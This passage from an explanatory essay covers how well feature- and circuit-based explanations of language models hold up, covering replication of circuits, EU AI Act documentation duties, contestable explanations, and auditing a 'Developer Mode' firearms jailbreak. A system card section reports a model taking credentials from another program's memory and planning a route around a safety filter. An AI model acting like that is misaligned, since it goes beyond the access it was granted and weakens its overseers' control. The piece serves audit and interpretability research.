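The smallest circuits make this conclusion less secure. They have 10 connections, make up a third of the usable results, and were about 51% accurate, which is close to guessing between two names. Two circuits that can't do the task will show no meaningful agreement, even if they belong to the same mechanism. Such circuits may have survived because comprehensiveness usually measures how much performance drops when a circuit is removed, and a circuit can matter to the model without being able to do the task alone. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and matched on 92% of prompts, so a low kappa for them means only that their rare mistakes fell on different prompts.

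The two studies also used different search methods. Makou and colleagues used ACDC, which tests the removal of each connection, with one threshold per model chosen to balance circuit size against accuracy. Mahale's methods use gradients to score the connections separately. Makou and colleagues tried a method of this type on their larger models and found that its circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. GPT-2 small is smaller than those models, so the gap may differ there.

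The tasks also differed, although Makou and colleagues' main findings held in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement too. They didn't vary the ablation method or the metric, or turn their circuits into written statements. Two interchangeable circuits could still lead analysts to file contradictory claims about which layers matter.

Mahale's results cover one model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160M, one of the models that Makou and colleagues used, was planned but hadn't run by August 2026. The replication would be more informative if it applied Makou and colleagues' transfer and interchange tests to the circuits that can do the task.

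### What the EU AI Act requires

Mahale based the statements on the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists the technical documentation that providers of high-risk AI systems must prepare. Point 2(b) includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Point 2(e) concerns human oversight, including technical measures that help deployers (the organisations using the system) interpret its outputs. Mahale's quotation of point 2(e) leaves out the deployers, so readers could more easily mistake the point for a requirement to explain the model's internals.

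Annex IV requires information about testing, including signed and dated test reports. It doesn't mention circuits or features, and a provider could describe a system's general logic without either. If a provider included a circuit, Mahale's results would be relevant to how much weight it deserves, but they don't show that providers need to include one.

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives individuals a separate right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rely on certain high-risk systems, such as those used to assess loan or job applicants. It wouldn't normally cover a chatbot's answer to a jailbreak. General-purpose AI models have their own chapter in the Act, so a jailbreak of a chat model doesn't by itself make Annex IV apply.

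The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The regulation didn't change Annex IV.

It is less clear when Article 86 will have practical effect. The regulation didn't postpone the chapter it belongs to, and before the change, artificialintelligenceact.eu's page on *Article 86* listed its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed, so it is uncertain how much anyone can use the right before December 2027.

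### A challenge doesn't need a unique explanation

BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions. This is less demanding than identifying the one true cause. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, not prove that the decision was wrong, so that somebody has to review the case.

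In an example from Huang and Grote, an employer's model rejects an applicant called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience, but he would also have been hired if he had been white. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to challenge the decision on the basis of race, even though that isn't the minimal explanation. Both counterfactuals are true, and the first doesn't make the second any less troubling. They allow a non-minimal counterfactual to be used in this way only if the decision shouldn't depend on the feature it changes and the dependence is robust enough to justify a review.

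The problem for Kenji is therefore missing explanations rather than tied ones, since the employer might mention only his experience. Combinations of features can also matter. An applicant might have been hired as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of another race. If each inadmissible feature has one alternative value, testing every combination of $n$ features takes $2^n-1$ counterfactuals, which is 3 for two features, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

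Huang and Grote would let people choose which counterfactuals to test, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the law. They accept a limit on the number of queries, because unlimited access could expose private data or allow someone to reconstruct the model. They also note that counterfactuals are inefficient for finding some errors. For example, if a bank has recorded the wrong debts for an applicant, showing the applicant the record is easier.

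An auditor of a chat model could use the same approach. Suppose the developer says that refusals don't depend on whether a user claims special privileges. If removing the words "Developer Mode" from the firearms prompt restored the refusal, and the same happened with similar prompts, the auditor would have grounds to challenge the developer, even if LOCA found a shorter explanation. However, a developer who claims to have closed every route to a harmful answer can't rely on one explanation, because it may leave out a route that is still open.

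The auditor should also choose some of the tests. For LOCA, that means choosing prompts, layers and feature dictionaries after the developer has committed to a claim. Computing time is unlikely to be a serious obstacle, but the auditor would need access to the model's activations.

### Feature evidence in a system card

AI companies already publish evidence from features. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes an investigation into why earlier versions sometimes took destructive or unauthorised actions. In one case, a user asked the model to submit a signed code change. The model lacked the necessary credentials and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory.

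Anthropic used an autoencoder and found that a feature for unsafe and risky code was most active when the model proposed reading the program's memory. As a check, researchers used an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in words. Its descriptions also suggested that the model was trying to extract secrets and that the approach was risky. Anthropic concluded that the model had some awareness of the risk, but found no clear evidence that it knew the action was wrong.

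The second tool made more of a difference in another case. A safety filter had stopped the model from adding a dangerous permission to a script, and the model planned a way around the filter. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations became active. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate, though an analyst who saw only the features might have concluded that it was knowingly concealing something wrong. Anthropic interpreted the features as reflecting the attempt to get around a check, without showing that the model thought this was wrong.

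Anthropic also tested features by steering. In the credentials case, strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model more likely to refuse, while weakening it made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Both changes reduced the search for credentials, so the same feature supports two opposite counterfactual explanations. A report that gave only one would be accurate but misleading about the feature's role. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the unwanted action more common, and only stronger steering led to refusals.

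These checks are better than relying on a feature's label, but they are not an independent audit. Anthropic chose the transcripts and picked candidate features partly by what their labels suggested. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, the autoencoder covered a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic doesn't report repeating the steering experiments with a second autoencoder. It also didn't run them on the final model, and it found that the effects of individual features often changed during training. An auditor would need to repeat the important tests on the version people use.

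Reviewing the documentation can't replace those tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, compares system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the cards are. It doesn't evaluate the models themselves.

### What a report should disclose

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes rules for papers that make causal claims about a model's internals. Authors should state that the claim is causal, say how their method supports it and list the assumptions it depends on. They should also test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false. For LOCA, one assumption is that a patch doesn't work by activating a normally inactive pathway.

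Lin and Liu searched ten papers for a section on such assumptions and found none. They also report finding none in a larger sample of 30, but that result is weak evidence because the people coding those papers saw only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue.

Lan and colleagues' draft checklist includes random seeds and how a greedy search breaks ties, both easy to leave out of a report. They warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be poor. Mahale proposes that companies also publish the range of settings they consider defensible, the program that turns results into claims, and how many analyses they discarded under each setting.

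For the firearms jailbreak, a useful report would include the following:

| Disclosure | Details |
|---|---|
| Method | How LOCA scores patches, when it stops, and whether anyone pruned the list afterwards |
| Settings | Model version, layer, feature dictionary and its seed, token matching, limit on patches, and test for refusal |
| Alternatives | Lists found with other settings or after forbidding earlier patches, along with failed searches |
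| Common ground | Shared token positions, features or directions, and whether the lists act on the same refusal signal |
| Selection | Who chose the prompt and the published list, and whether they fixed the rule before seeing the results |

The claim can be only as specific as what the explanations have in common. Suppose a developer runs LOCA at layer 11 with seven dictionaries and three ways of matching tokens, producing 21 lists. In 17 of them, a patch strengthens some feature related to harm, but only six of the 21 include a counterpart to the original "harmful requests" feature. The claim that strengthening a harm-related feature helps restore the refusal has 81% support and would pass Mahale's rule at a tolerance of 20%. The same claim about the original feature has 29% support and would fail. The developer should report both counts, along with the results for random lists of the same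 length. If 17 of 21 random lists also strengthened a harm-related feature, the agreement among the LOCA lists would be no evidence for the claim.
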